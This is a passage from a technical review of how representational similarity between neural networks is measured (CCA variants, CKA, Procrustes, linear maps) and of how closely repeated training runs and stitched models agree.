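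CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the main one, even though the low-variance direction may be mostly noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, first reduces each space to the principal components that explain 99% of its variance. It then averages the CCA correlations between the reduced spaces, so a score of 1 doesn't show whether the discarded 1% also matches.

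SVCCA also loses CCA's full invariance, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out, because a linear map can change which components SVCCA keeps. Suppose a space has two directions with variances 1 and 0.5. SVCCA keeps both. If a linear map stretches the first direction tenfold, its variance becomes 100. The second direction then accounts for only 0.5% of the total variance, so SVCCA drops it.

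Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean of the correlations, Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ. The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute inner products between the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in X and the activations of each unit of X. Directions that account for more of X's activity therefore get more weight. Swapping the networks can change the score, since the weights come from X alone. Rotating X can also change it, because the absolute values depend on the axes. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the regression R² for predicting X from Y.

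### Comparing pairs of inputs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching directions altogether. Within each network, one computes the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives the n by n matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. These have the same size however many units the networks have, and their entries correspond. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, and it simplifies to

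CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is 1 when the two matrices are proportional, so a rotation or reflection and a uniform change of scale map one space onto the other. It is 0 when no unit of X correlates with any unit of Y.

Papers often report "CKA" without specifying the version. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 versions in five code packages, and these versions gave widely varying scores for the same pair of datasets.

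Mutual nearest-neighbour scores use only local information. For each input, they count how many of its k nearest neighbours, usually by cosine similarity, are the same in both spaces. The score is this count divided by k, averaged over all inputs. It equals 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both spaces, even if the distances differ. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. If two lists of ten share five neighbours, the score is 0.5 in the first version and 5/15, or 0.33, in the variant.

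The table shows which changes to a space leave each score unchanged. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) gives proofs for linear CKA and neighbour overlap.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Perfect score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression R² (X predicts Y) | Same | Same | Same if applied to X | Y is a linear function of X |
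| Mean CCA, mean squared CCA | Same | Same | Same | The narrower space is a linear function of the wider |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same only if the retained subspace is unchanged | As for CCA, within the retained directions |
| PWCCA (weights from X) | Same if applied to Y | Same | Same if applied to Y | X is a linear function of Y |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Same only after rescaling | Changes | The spaces differ by a rotation or reflection |
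| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Changes | The spaces differ by a rotation or reflection and a scale |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (cosine) | Same | Same | Changes | Every input has the same neighbours |

### CKA is CCA weighted by variance

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote these scores in terms of principal components, which makes their relationship visible. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component and μⱼ the variance of Y along its j-th. Let cᵢⱼ be the correlation, across inputs, between these two components. Then, with sums over all i and j,

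mean squared CCA = Σ cᵢⱼ² / p

regression R² (X predicts Y) = Σ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / Σ μⱼ

linear CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σ λᵢ² · √Σ μⱼ²)

CCA weights all pairs of components equally. Regression weights each pair by its variance in the target space, and CKA weights each pair by its variance in both spaces. If all directions in each space had the same variance and the spaces had the same dimension, CKA would equal mean squared CCA.

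The canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, gives measures between CCA and CKA. It weights each principal component by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the component's variance and κ is a setting the researcher chooses. At κ = 0 every weight is 1, which gives CCA. As κ grows, the weights become nearly proportional to λ, and a suitably normalised score approaches CKA.

The two three-label models above, which make identical predictions, show how much the weighting matters. Suppose four inputs have embeddings (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) in the starred model. The map f′ = (a/2, b − a/2) sends them to (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Mean CCA is 1, and R² is 1 in both directions.

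To compute CKA, we can use sums of squares instead of variances because constant factors cancel. The sums of squares are 8 and 8 in the starred model and about 10.47 and 1.53 in the primed model. The two spaces are linearly related, so for each component of Y the squared correlations with the components of X add up to 1. The numerator is therefore 8 × (10.47 + 1.53) = 96. The denominator is √(8² + 8²) × √(10.47² + 1.53²), or about 119.7, so linear CKA is 0.80.

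The rescaled Procrustes similarity is 0.91. Neighbourhoods also change. In the starred model, the point (2, 0) is equally far from (0, 2) and (0, −2), but its image (1, −1) is 3.2 units from (0, 2) and 1.4 from (0, −2).

A stronger stretch can push CKA much lower. Suppose X has m dimensions with variance 1 in each, and Y is the same space with one axis stretched by a factor t. The stretched axis has variance t² and the others still have variance 1, so

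CKA = (t² + m − 1) / (√m · √(t⁴ + m − 1))

As t grows, t² dominates the numerator and t⁴ dominates the square root, so CKA approaches 1/√m. For m = 100, CKA is 0.80 at t = 3, 0.46 at t = 5 and 0.20 at t = 10, and its limit is 0.1. In a softmax model, the unembeddings can compensate for any of these stretches, so two models with identical outputs can have a linear CKA of about 0.1 and a mean CCA of 1.

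If variance is uneven across the axes of both spaces, CKA can be arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose X has variances 100 and 1 along two axes, and Y has variances 1 and 100 along the same axes. CKA is then 200/10,001, or about 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a related result for hidden layers by constructing pairs of networks that compute the same function but whose linear CKA tends to zero.

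CKA can also be high when most directions in one network have no counterpart in the other. Suppose two networks share one direction, with variance 1, and each has 1,000 further directions with variance 0.001 that are uncorrelated with anything in the other network. Linear CKA is 1/1.001, or about 0.999. But the shared direction carries only half of each network's variance, so even the best linear map from one network to the other has an R² of 0.5. Mean CCA is about 0.001.

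### Which differences should a measure ignore?

Klabunde and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be invariant to exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. The dispute over linear maps is about what counts as equivalent.

Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against similarity scores that ignore every invertible linear map. One is a theorem about sample size. Let X and Y be n by p matrices of rank n, with one row per input and one column per unit. If a score s does not change when an invertible linear map is applied to its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. So when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, all full-rank representations get the same score against a given Z, whatever the networks have learned.

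To prove this, we add p − n rows to each of X and Y to make invertible p by p matrices X⁺ and Y⁺. We can do this because X and Y have rank n, so the n rows of each are linearly independent. The matrix A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is invertible and satisfies XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The condition is easy to meet by accident. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over an image, has one unit per filter and position. With 96 filters on a 32 by 32 grid, it has 98,304 units, nearly twice the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) notes that canonical correlations also increase before the width reaches the number of inputs. Enough data solves the problem. A language model's last embedding has at most thousands of dimensions, and researchers can feed the model millions of pieces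 of text. The theorem is therefore a reason to use many more inputs than units, but it doesn't show that ignoring linear maps is wrong.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on sample size, is that stretching a layer's activations changes how the network trains. Rotating them doesn't change the distribution of training trajectories if the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution. Scale is also useful in practice. Methods that transfer the style of one image to another rely on distances between activations, which depend mostly on the large principal components. A score that is unaffected by linear maps can't distinguish two networks that agree only in their largest components from two that agree only in their smallest.

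A similarity score that ignores rotations, reflections and the rescaling of individual units also ignores every other invertible linear map, so it can't be a compromise between these positions. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection.

Identifiability theory starts from a model's outputs instead of its training process. Nielsen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a similarity measure should ignore exactly the transformations that leave the model's output distribution unchanged. For the last embedding of a softmax model, these are the invertible linear maps, which CCA ignores. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) add that such measures suit the identifiability question but are not the right ones in general.

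They also proved a bound that links mean CCA to the outputs. Let d be the logit distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits after centring. Let m be the embedding dimension and μ the variance of the first model's logits in the least variable of the m directions that the embedding can produce. Then

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

For example, with m = 2, μ = 1 and d² = 0.1, mean CCA is at least 0.95. If the logits hardly vary in some direction, μ is tiny and the bound guarantees very little.

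Mean CCA can also miss differences between models' predictions, because it compares the embeddings and the unembeddings separately. Suppose the second version of a model keeps all its embeddings but reverses the sign of every unembedding. Mean CCA is 1 for both, yet an image that had a 73% probability of being a cat in the two-label model now has a 27% probability. The 2026 paper therefore proposes another measure, d_rep. It computes a linear map from the two models' unembeddings, as in the proof of the linear identifiability theorem, rather than fitting one to the embeddings. It then averages the squared error over inputs and choices of labels. Provided that every choice of labels gives an invertible matrix, d_rep is zero exactly when the models' predictions are identical. Nonzero values are harder to interpret, because doubling the first model's embeddings and halving its unembeddings doubles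 d_rep without changing any predictions.

The maps that leave the output unchanged depend on the layer, so the identifiability principle doesn't always favour CCA. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applies the principle to the hidden layers of transformers, where orthogonal maps leave the output unchanged if the network uses RMSNorm. If it uses LayerNorm, a similar normalisation that also subtracts the mean, only the orthogonal maps that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed do so. None of these maps changes CKA or the Procrustes distance.

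Karasan also gives an example of a statistic that is not invariant enough. A common way to count the meaningful components in a set of activations is to compare the components' variances with those obtained after shuffling each unit's values separately. The variances after shuffling depend on the choice of axes. When Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, even though the model's function and the observed variances stayed the same.

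CCA and regression directly test whether a linear map relates two spaces, given enough inputs. CKA is less suitable for this because such a map can exist even when the score is low, and a high score doesn't establish that the map holds in low-variance directions. CKA and the Procrustes distance are better suited to testing whether two networks also have the same geometry, which the training argument gives some reason to expect.

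### The layer-matching test

In 2019 the strongest evidence for CKA was a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 11.1% with PWCCA, between 9.9% and 15.1% with SVCCA, 10.6% with mean squared CCA and 1.4% with mean CCA. Guessing would score about 11% with the logits left out.

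The layers also differed greatly in width, so this result doesn't show that ignoring linear maps is a mistake. The early layers had thousands of units and the last one had 64, and a measure that rises with width will tend to pick a wide layer whatever it contains. Kornblith and colleagues ran the same test on transformers trained to translate English into German, in which all 12 sublayers have the same width. They used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units in a sublayer. Depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations, mean squared CCA found the right sublayer 88% to 95% of the time, and linear CKA did so 74% to 96% of the time. Width and sample size therefore probably explain much of CCA's failure on the image networks.

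The transformers did provide some evidence that scale matters. Their attention and feed-forward sublayers had features of different scales, and this difference was consistent across training runs, a pattern that CKA revealed but CCA could not.

Two corresponding layers can also pass the test and still differ substantially, whichever measure is used, because each only has to be more similar to its counterpart than to the other layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in the image networks' last layer before the logits, two runs shared only about 10 of 64 dimensions, roughly the number of classes. A score weighted by variance can identify the corresponding layer from those few dimensions alone.

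### What a score implies about linear probes

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe the difference between CCA and CKA in terms of linear readouts. They take a target z, which assigns a number to every input, and train one linear readout to predict z from X and another to predict it from Y. The inner product of the two lists of predictions measures how well the readouts agree. Harvey and colleagues average this inner product over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated, and then normalise.

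The average agreement between the two spaces' linear readouts depends on the penalty in the readouts' training objective. If the penalty applies only to the size of the predictions, the best readout is ordinary least squares up to scale, and the average agreement equals mean squared CCA. If it applies only to the size of the weights, the average agreement equals linear CKA. Penalising both gives ridge regression and a measure between mean squared CCA and linear CKA.

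A readout needs large weights to use a direction with little variance. CCA is therefore appropriate if the readout can easily have large weights, and CKA if it can't. The two camps' disagreement about stretching can be restated as one about how easily a later layer, or a researcher's probe, can amplify a weak signal.

Harvey and colleagues also compared the Procrustes distance with the average distance between the two readouts' predictions. If the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised spaces is small, the predictions must be close too. But the predictions can also be close when the Procrustes distance is large, if the spaces differ in many dimensions at once. The two networks with 1,000 faint private directions each are an example. With both spaces rescaled to the same total variance, their Procrustes distance is 1, out of a maximum of 1.41, although their CKA is 0.999. The faint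 directions together hold half the variance, but a readout with penalised weights barely uses them, so the predictions stay close.

These results concern averages over random targets, nearly all of which don't correspond to any concept a person would recognize. A particular concept could be easy to decode from both networks even if their average agreement is low, or it could lie in a low-variance direction that only one network has.

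Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured both mean CCA and the accuracy of linear probes for real concepts. They trained a teacher model on synthetic bird pictures to recognise 33 classes as well as attributes such as crest colour, and then trained student models to imitate its class predictions. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher classified 93% of the birds correctly, but their mean CCA with the teacher was 0.42, and linear probes recovered the attribute only 6% of the time, against 3% for guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's logits classified 92% correctly, with a mean CCA of 0.99 and probe accuracies of 72% to 75%. In this experiment, a low mean CCA accompanied a loss of decodable information that could not be seen from classification accuracy. The researchers didn't compare mean CCA with CKA, so the results don't establish which of them tracks such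 losses better.

### Fitting and testing a linear map

A researcher who wants to apply a probe trained on one network to another needs the linear map itself as well as a similarity score. A map between two 768-dimensional spaces has about 590,000 entries and, by the argument in Kornblith and colleagues' theorem, can fit 768 linearly independent inputs perfectly even if the networks have nothing in common. A good fit on the inputs used to estimate the map is therefore poor evidence that the networks are similar, so researchers have to test the map on other inputs, as Mikolov and colleagues did with their word vectors.

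The procedure starts by dividing the inputs into three sets, for fitting, tuning and testing. One subtracts the fitting set's column means from all three and estimates the map on the fitting set, usually by ridge regression:

B = (XᵀX + κI)⁻¹ XᵀY

The penalty κ limits how much B uses directions in which X hardly varies. It multiplies the contribution of each principal component of X by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the component's sum of squares. With κ = 10, a component with λ = 1,000 keeps 99% of its contribution and one with λ = 1 keeps 9%. One chooses the κ that predicts best on the tuning set and then computes R² once on the test set. Held-out R² has no lower limit, and a negative value means the map predicts worse than the average activation does.

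Kornblith and colleagues accept that regularisation improves predictions for new inputs, but object that it makes "similarity" more ambiguous. With a strong penalty, a poor fit in the low-variance directions may reflect the penalty strength κ rather than a difference between the networks. It helps to report κ and check whether a smaller value changes the result much.

One should also fit and test a map in the opposite direction. If X predicts Y well but Y predicts X badly, Y holds only part of what X holds, and no invertible map relates them. Unless the fit is perfect, the two fitted maps also won't be exact inverses. For example, if two one-dimensional spaces both have variance 1 and their values have a correlation of 0.9, the least-squares slope is 0.9 in each direction, so mapping a value to the other space and back multiplies it by 0.81.

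R² can be high in both directions even when the maps predict many dimensions poorly, because it weights each dimension by its variance. Suppose 10 of 100 dimensions carry 99% of the variance in each space, and the maps predict those 10 perfectly and the other 90 not at all. R² is then 0.99 in both directions, but mean CCA is 0.1. Reporting the error for each principal component, or mean CCA on the test inputs, would reveal the poor predictions.

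Fitting only a rotation and a uniform scale to the same inputs shows how much of the agreement needs a general linear map. For the four points in the three-label example, the best rotation and scale explain 83% of the variance in the primed model's embeddings. A linear map also explains the remaining 17%, because it can stretch some directions more than others.

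## How closely do repeated training runs of one model agree?

The cleanest test of linear agreement compares networks that share an architecture, a training set and an objective, and differ only in their random seeds. Their corresponding layers have the same width, so an invertible linear map between them can exist. Any error that remains under the best linear map comes from the randomness of training.

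Early results suggested that a linear map between the hidden layers of two networks would leave a large error. Li and colleagues found that some units in one network had no good counterpart in another. In a 2018 study cited by Kornblith and colleagues, Wang and colleagues searched pairs of networks for matching groups of units, in which each unit was a linear combination of the other network's group to within a set tolerance. If one layer had been an exact linear transformation of the other, the largest matching groups would have included every unit, but in intermediate layers they were very small.

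### Wider networks agree more

In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues found closer agreement using linear CKA, which gives little weight to directions of low variance. They trained image networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations and compared them on test images. As width increased, the similarity between networks of the same width approached 1. Early layers came close to 1 at smaller widths than later layers.

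Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. If each narrow network had learned a noisy version of the widest network's representation, it should have been closer to the widest network than to another network of its own width. Narrow networks therefore seem to share some features that wider networks lack or weight less heavily.

Part of the trend with width would occur without training. As a layer with random weights gets wider, the inner products between different inputs' activations converge to fixed values, up to scale. The CKA between two untrained networks therefore approaches 1 as well, so a pair of untrained networks of the same width is the natural baseline. Kornblith and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones and found much lower similarity. Training therefore changes the representation a lot, and in much the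 same way from different starting points, at least in the directions with the most variance.

### Agreement at the last layer

A year later, Roeder and colleagues used mean CCA to measure linear agreement at the layer their theorem covers. They began with a simulation that meets all the theorem's conditions. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and divided them radially into 18 classes, far more than the three that a two-dimensional embedding requires. They fitted a network to these classes, then used its predictions as the ground truth for two new networks with the same architecture but different initial weights, so both could represent the true distribution exactly. Mean CCA between the two new networks' embeddings reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

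This is an easy case because the inputs are also two-dimensional. Two embeddings that roughly preserve the layout of the plane are nearly linearly related even if the networks have learned little.

In a harder experiment, Roeder and colleagues used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, training each network to match a patch from the top half of an image with one from the bottom half. Mean CCA between separately trained networks rose during training. It also increased with the amount of training data and with the width of the hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

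The embedding had 64 dimensions throughout, so the increase doesn't come from comparing wider spaces. More data and more capacity should both bring a network closer to the limit in which the theorem holds, so these trends fit the theory. Roeder and colleagues give no untrained or shuffled baseline, so the trends are more informative than the absolute scores.

Across four published GPT-2 models, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. The correlations were computed on about 2,000 sentences by reducing each layer to its leading 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, applying CCA and averaging over all pairs of models.

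The GPT-2 models differ in width and depth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, because their embeddings differ in size, from 768 to 1,600 dimensions. The difference in depth may explain part of the contrast between layers. The last layer of every model feeds directly into the next-token prediction, while an intermediate layer of a 12-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 48-layer one.

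### Do repeated runs make the same predictions?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made it much easier to isolate the effect of the random seed on language models. It extends Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine new training runs for each of five models, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size. Each seed changes the initial weights and how the training code shuffles documents and packs them into sequences.

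The theorem assumes that two models make the same predictions, but these runs often make different ones. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science benchmarks, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

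The runs can also differ in quality. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in their training loss and finished as outliers in accuracy. A comparison of only two seeds could easily include such a run.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of five seeds per size. They used 4,662 tokens of held-out text and found four phases:

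| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall word frequencies, mostly ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Increasingly context-dependent |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | Context-dependent |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase each model's predictions moved closer to the true distribution but further from those of models trained with other seeds. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. For rare tokens, predictions differed more between seeds at the end than at initialisation. They agreed much better for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of".

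The early peak in agreement is weak evidence that the embeddings are similar. When models predict the same word frequencies whatever the context, their logits hardly vary between inputs, so the bound on mean CCA guarantees almost nothing, however close the predictions are. The divergence in the third phase also doesn't necessarily appear in the latent spaces, which Fehlauer and colleagues didn't compare.

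Van der Wal and colleagues examined the runs' representations by training linear probes on a weighted combination of all layers. The probes covered seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. Their accuracy was stable across seeds, so the researchers concluded that the representations remain similar.

Linear agreement requires stable probe accuracy, but stable accuracy is far from enough to establish it. The seven tasks involve only a small part of a space with hundreds of dimensions, and two runs could differ arbitrarily in the rest. Even on a single task, two probes can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different words.

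### Permutation, rigid map or linear map

Nelson and colleagues fitted three kinds of map to the same pairs of trained models. The first could only reorder the units and flip their signs. The second could rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale the space, so it was slightly more flexible than the rigid maps in their theorem. The third was a linear map fitted by least squares. They took representations from the penultimate layer of Pythia-160M and of ResNet-18, an image classifier. For the masked autoencoders, they averaged the embeddings of all the patches in an image.

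The table gives the average distance between a mapped representation and its target as a fraction of the latent space's diameter (the largest distance between any two representations).

| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid with scaling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
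| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

One of the two autoencoder pairs combines models of different sizes, so it isn't a pure seed comparison.

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of GPT-type models as "excellent". The error is 13% of the diameter, which is hard to interpret because the diameter depends on the two most distant inputs, and most inputs may lie much closer together.

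We can still work out a minimum for the share of variance that a map misses. The variance of a set of points, meaning their mean squared distance from the average, is half the mean squared distance between two randomly chosen points. If the diameter is Δ, the variance is therefore at most Δ²/2. An average error of eΔ implies a mean squared error of at least e²Δ². The map therefore misses at least

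e²Δ² / (Δ²/2) = 2e²

of the variance. For the linear map between the Pythia models, this is 2 × 0.131², or 3.4%. For the ResNet-18 pair it is 6.1%, and for the two autoencoder pairs 0.3% and 0.5%.

The true shares could be much higher. Suppose a few extreme inputs make the diameter so large that the root mean squared distance from the average is only 0.2Δ. The variance is then 0.04Δ², and the linear map between the Pythia models fails to explain at least 43% of it. Without knowing the variance, or the error of a map between unrelated representations, we can't tell whether an error of 0.131 means good or mediocre agreement. That error is also about three times the linear errors for the autoencoders.

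The errors are probably somewhat too low as well, because Nelson and colleagues fitted each map and measured its error on the same inputs, without penalising large entries in the map. This favours the linear map most, because it has about twice as many free parameters as a rotation.

The pattern across models is also surprising, because the theory predicts agreement up to a linear map for Pythia and near agreement up to a rigid map for the autoencoders and ResNet-18. Replacing the rigid map with a linear one reduced the error by only 13% for Pythia, compared with 67% and 54% for the autoencoders. The autoencoders' latent spaces therefore appear to be stretched considerably relative to each other, unless overfitting explains the improvement. Stretching explains little of Pythia's error. Differences in the two runs' predictions may explain some of the rest, since small Pythia models trained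 from different seeds never fully reconverge.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to align the spaces without using paired inputs. They applied independent component analysis (ICA) to each space separately, which finds axes from that space's statistics alone, and then matched the axes by reordering them and flipping signs. This achieved 25% of the rigid map's improvement over a permutation for Pythia, and between 38% and 59% for the other pairs. Each run's own statistics therefore fix part of the rotation between the spaces, but finding the rest requires paired inputs.

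### Autoencoders with controlled distortion

In another experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested whether decoders that preserve distances make training runs agree more closely. They trained pairs of small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The two networks in a pair started from different initial weights, and each compressed an image to two numbers.

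The weight matrices were orthogonal, so any distortion of distances came from the nonlinearity, a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a number α between 0 and 1. The decoder had three layers, so it could change the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5, 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 1 for α = 1.

The average error after the best rigid map fell with the measured distortion, as the theorem predicts, even though the autoencoders didn't reconstruct the images perfectly. The analysis left out 11 of the 60 runs because their reconstructions were especially poor.

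The result at α = 1 follows from simpler mathematics, because the whole network is linear. The best two-dimensional linear code for a set of images gives each image's position in the plane of the set's two leading principal components. With orthogonal weights, two runs that find this plane can differ only in how they orient it. The intermediate values of α are more informative, because the networks are nonlinear and their agreement still improves gradually.

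Nelson and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders on each digit. Two runs on all ten digits might arrange the digits' clusters differently. Single-digit autoencoders can't differ in this way but showed the same trend, so rearranged clusters probably don't explain the errors in the main experiment.

Methods that align networks through angles work better when runs differ by a rotation than when they differ by a general linear map. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that independently trained models have different coordinates but similar angles between related concepts. Relative representations, a method in this doctoral thesis, describe each input by its angles to a shared set of reference inputs. If two spaces differ only by a rotation and a uniform scale, these descriptions match without any fitted map. Stretching some directions more than others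 changes the angles, so the masked autoencoders above would probably match less well than their small linear errors suggest.

### Hidden layers of language models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine seeds of Pythia-70m at seven points along the residual stream, from the input of the first block to the output of the last. For each of the other eight seeds, it uses Procrustes analysis to find the orthogonal map that brings the seed's activations closest to those of seed 1.

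To test these maps, McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation vector by a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder trained on seed 1 reconstructed the other seeds' activations poorly, with an average explained variance (R²) at the seven points ranging from −2.11 to 0.75. After the orthogonal map, the range was 0.85 to 0.99.

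This test can't establish McCann's conclusion that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates, because a high score requires little more than a similar overall spread of activations. In a two-layer transformer trained to match brackets, McCann also gave the autoencoder random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98, even though these vectors carry no information about any input. Rotated activations from other seeds scored only slightly higher, at 0.98 to 0.99.

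Another of McCann's tests compares the models input by input, measuring how well the activity of each dictionary direction across tokens correlates between two seeds. Without alignment, the average correlation in Pythia-70m was below 0.08 at every point. After the orthogonal map, it was between 0.25 and 0.44. The map therefore recovers a real but incomplete correspondence between the runs. These correlations may overstate the disagreement, because a small error in an activation vector can switch a dictionary direction on or off.

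The correlation was lowest at the last point before the output layer, where Roeder and colleagues found the strongest agreement. The two results are compatible because CCA, unlike an orthogonal map, allows stretching. The identifiability theorem also permits stretching at this layer. McCann attributes the remaining difference partly to a non-orthogonal component but didn't fit a general linear map to measure it. A linear map gave a small gain in Nelson and colleagues' Pythia-160M pair, which suggests that stretching is only part of the explanation.

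McCann also found that the fitted maps looked like random rotations. Their distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The nearest permutation was only 7% closer to the maps than the identity was, about as expected by chance. Individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no particular counterparts in another run. However, maps fitted to two unrelated networks would probably look just as random, so this result is not evidence that the representations agree.

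The coordinates also change within a single run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of seed 1 at one layer by applying an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint to the other. The explained variance was −0.86 without alignment and 0.73 after the orthogonal map, compared with 0.91 on the checkpoint used to train the autoencoder. The aligned score of 0.73 is lower than the scores for aligned final models from different seeds. Two finished models from different seeds may therefore be more alike than a finished model and its own early checkpoint, though this comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints.

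*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a weaker kind of agreement across three seeds of several language models, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The researchers computed the CKA between every pair of layers within each run, and the resulting tables of scores correlated above 0.99 across seeds. The layers of each run therefore relate to one another in nearly the same way. For example, two neighbouring layers are about as similar in one run as in another. This comparison doesn't test whether any layer of one run maps onto the same layer of another.

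### Which map do separate runs need?

In the layers that Nelson and colleagues compared, reordering the units is not enough to align the runs. For the ResNet-18 pair, the formula above implies that the best permutation leaves at least 29% of the variance unexplained. A rotation achieved most of a general linear map's improvement over a permutation, with 78% for Pythia-160M and 85% for ResNet-18. For the autoencoders, the figures were 55% and 67%, so stretching mattered more.

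Permutations, combined with rescaling, did better in the stitching experiments by Godfrey and colleagues. Errors in every direction add to distance in proportion to their size, but they affect stitching results only if they change the later layers' decisions. Godfrey and colleagues also trained their maps to preserve accuracy, and they studied layers where the ReLU ties features to individual units. A transformer's residual stream has no such nonlinearity applied directly to its coordinates, which fits McCann's finding that permutations barely help there.

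A researcher who wants to move a probe between two runs of a transformer should therefore expect to need at least a rotation, and should check on new inputs whether a general linear map works better. There is a theoretical reason to try the general map at the last layer. For hidden layers, the existing measurements don't show how much it would help, because McCann fitted only orthogonal maps.

The share of variance that no linear map explains is at least about 3% for Pythia-160M and 6% for ResNet-18, but the published errors don't give a maximum. The share may well be smaller in larger models. Agreement increased with width in Kornblith and colleagues' image networks and Roeder and colleagues' contrastive models, and larger Pythia models made more similar predictions late in training. But the largest PolyPythias have only 410 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Madaan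 and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different seeds in 2024, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were not public.

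## Does the agreement extend to models with different architectures, sizes or data?

No theorem guarantees that models with different architectures, training data or objectives will learn the same representation up to a linear transformation. Roeder and colleagues' result applies only when two models assign the same probabilities to the same labels, which models trained on different data rarely do. Models with different designs also tend to have layers of different widths. No invertible matrix can relate such layers, though a linear map in one direction may still work. Researchers therefore fit a map from one model's space to the other's, use the mapped vectors for some task and measure how much performance drops.

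### Stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, were the first to join two networks in this way. They called two representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other. Such a map always exists if the first representation retains enough information to recover the image, so what matters is whether a simple map is enough. Their test has four steps:

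1. Cut two trained networks, A and B, at a chosen layer. Keep the lower layers of B, which process the input, and the upper layers of A, which produce the output.
2. Put a new linear layer between them. In a convolutional network, this layer applies one small matrix to the activations at every position in the image.
3. Freeze everything else and train the new layer on labelled images, so that the combined network classifies them correctly.
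4. Measure the combined network's error on new images and compare it with A's own error.

Lenc and Vedaldi took the upper layers from AlexNet, which had an error of 43% on ImageNet. They took the lower layers from three networks of similar but not identical design. One had learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of photographs of scenes) and one from both. With no stitching layer, the error was above 99%. With one, it was as follows:

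| Cut at convolutional layer | Lower layers trained on ImageNet | On both | On Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
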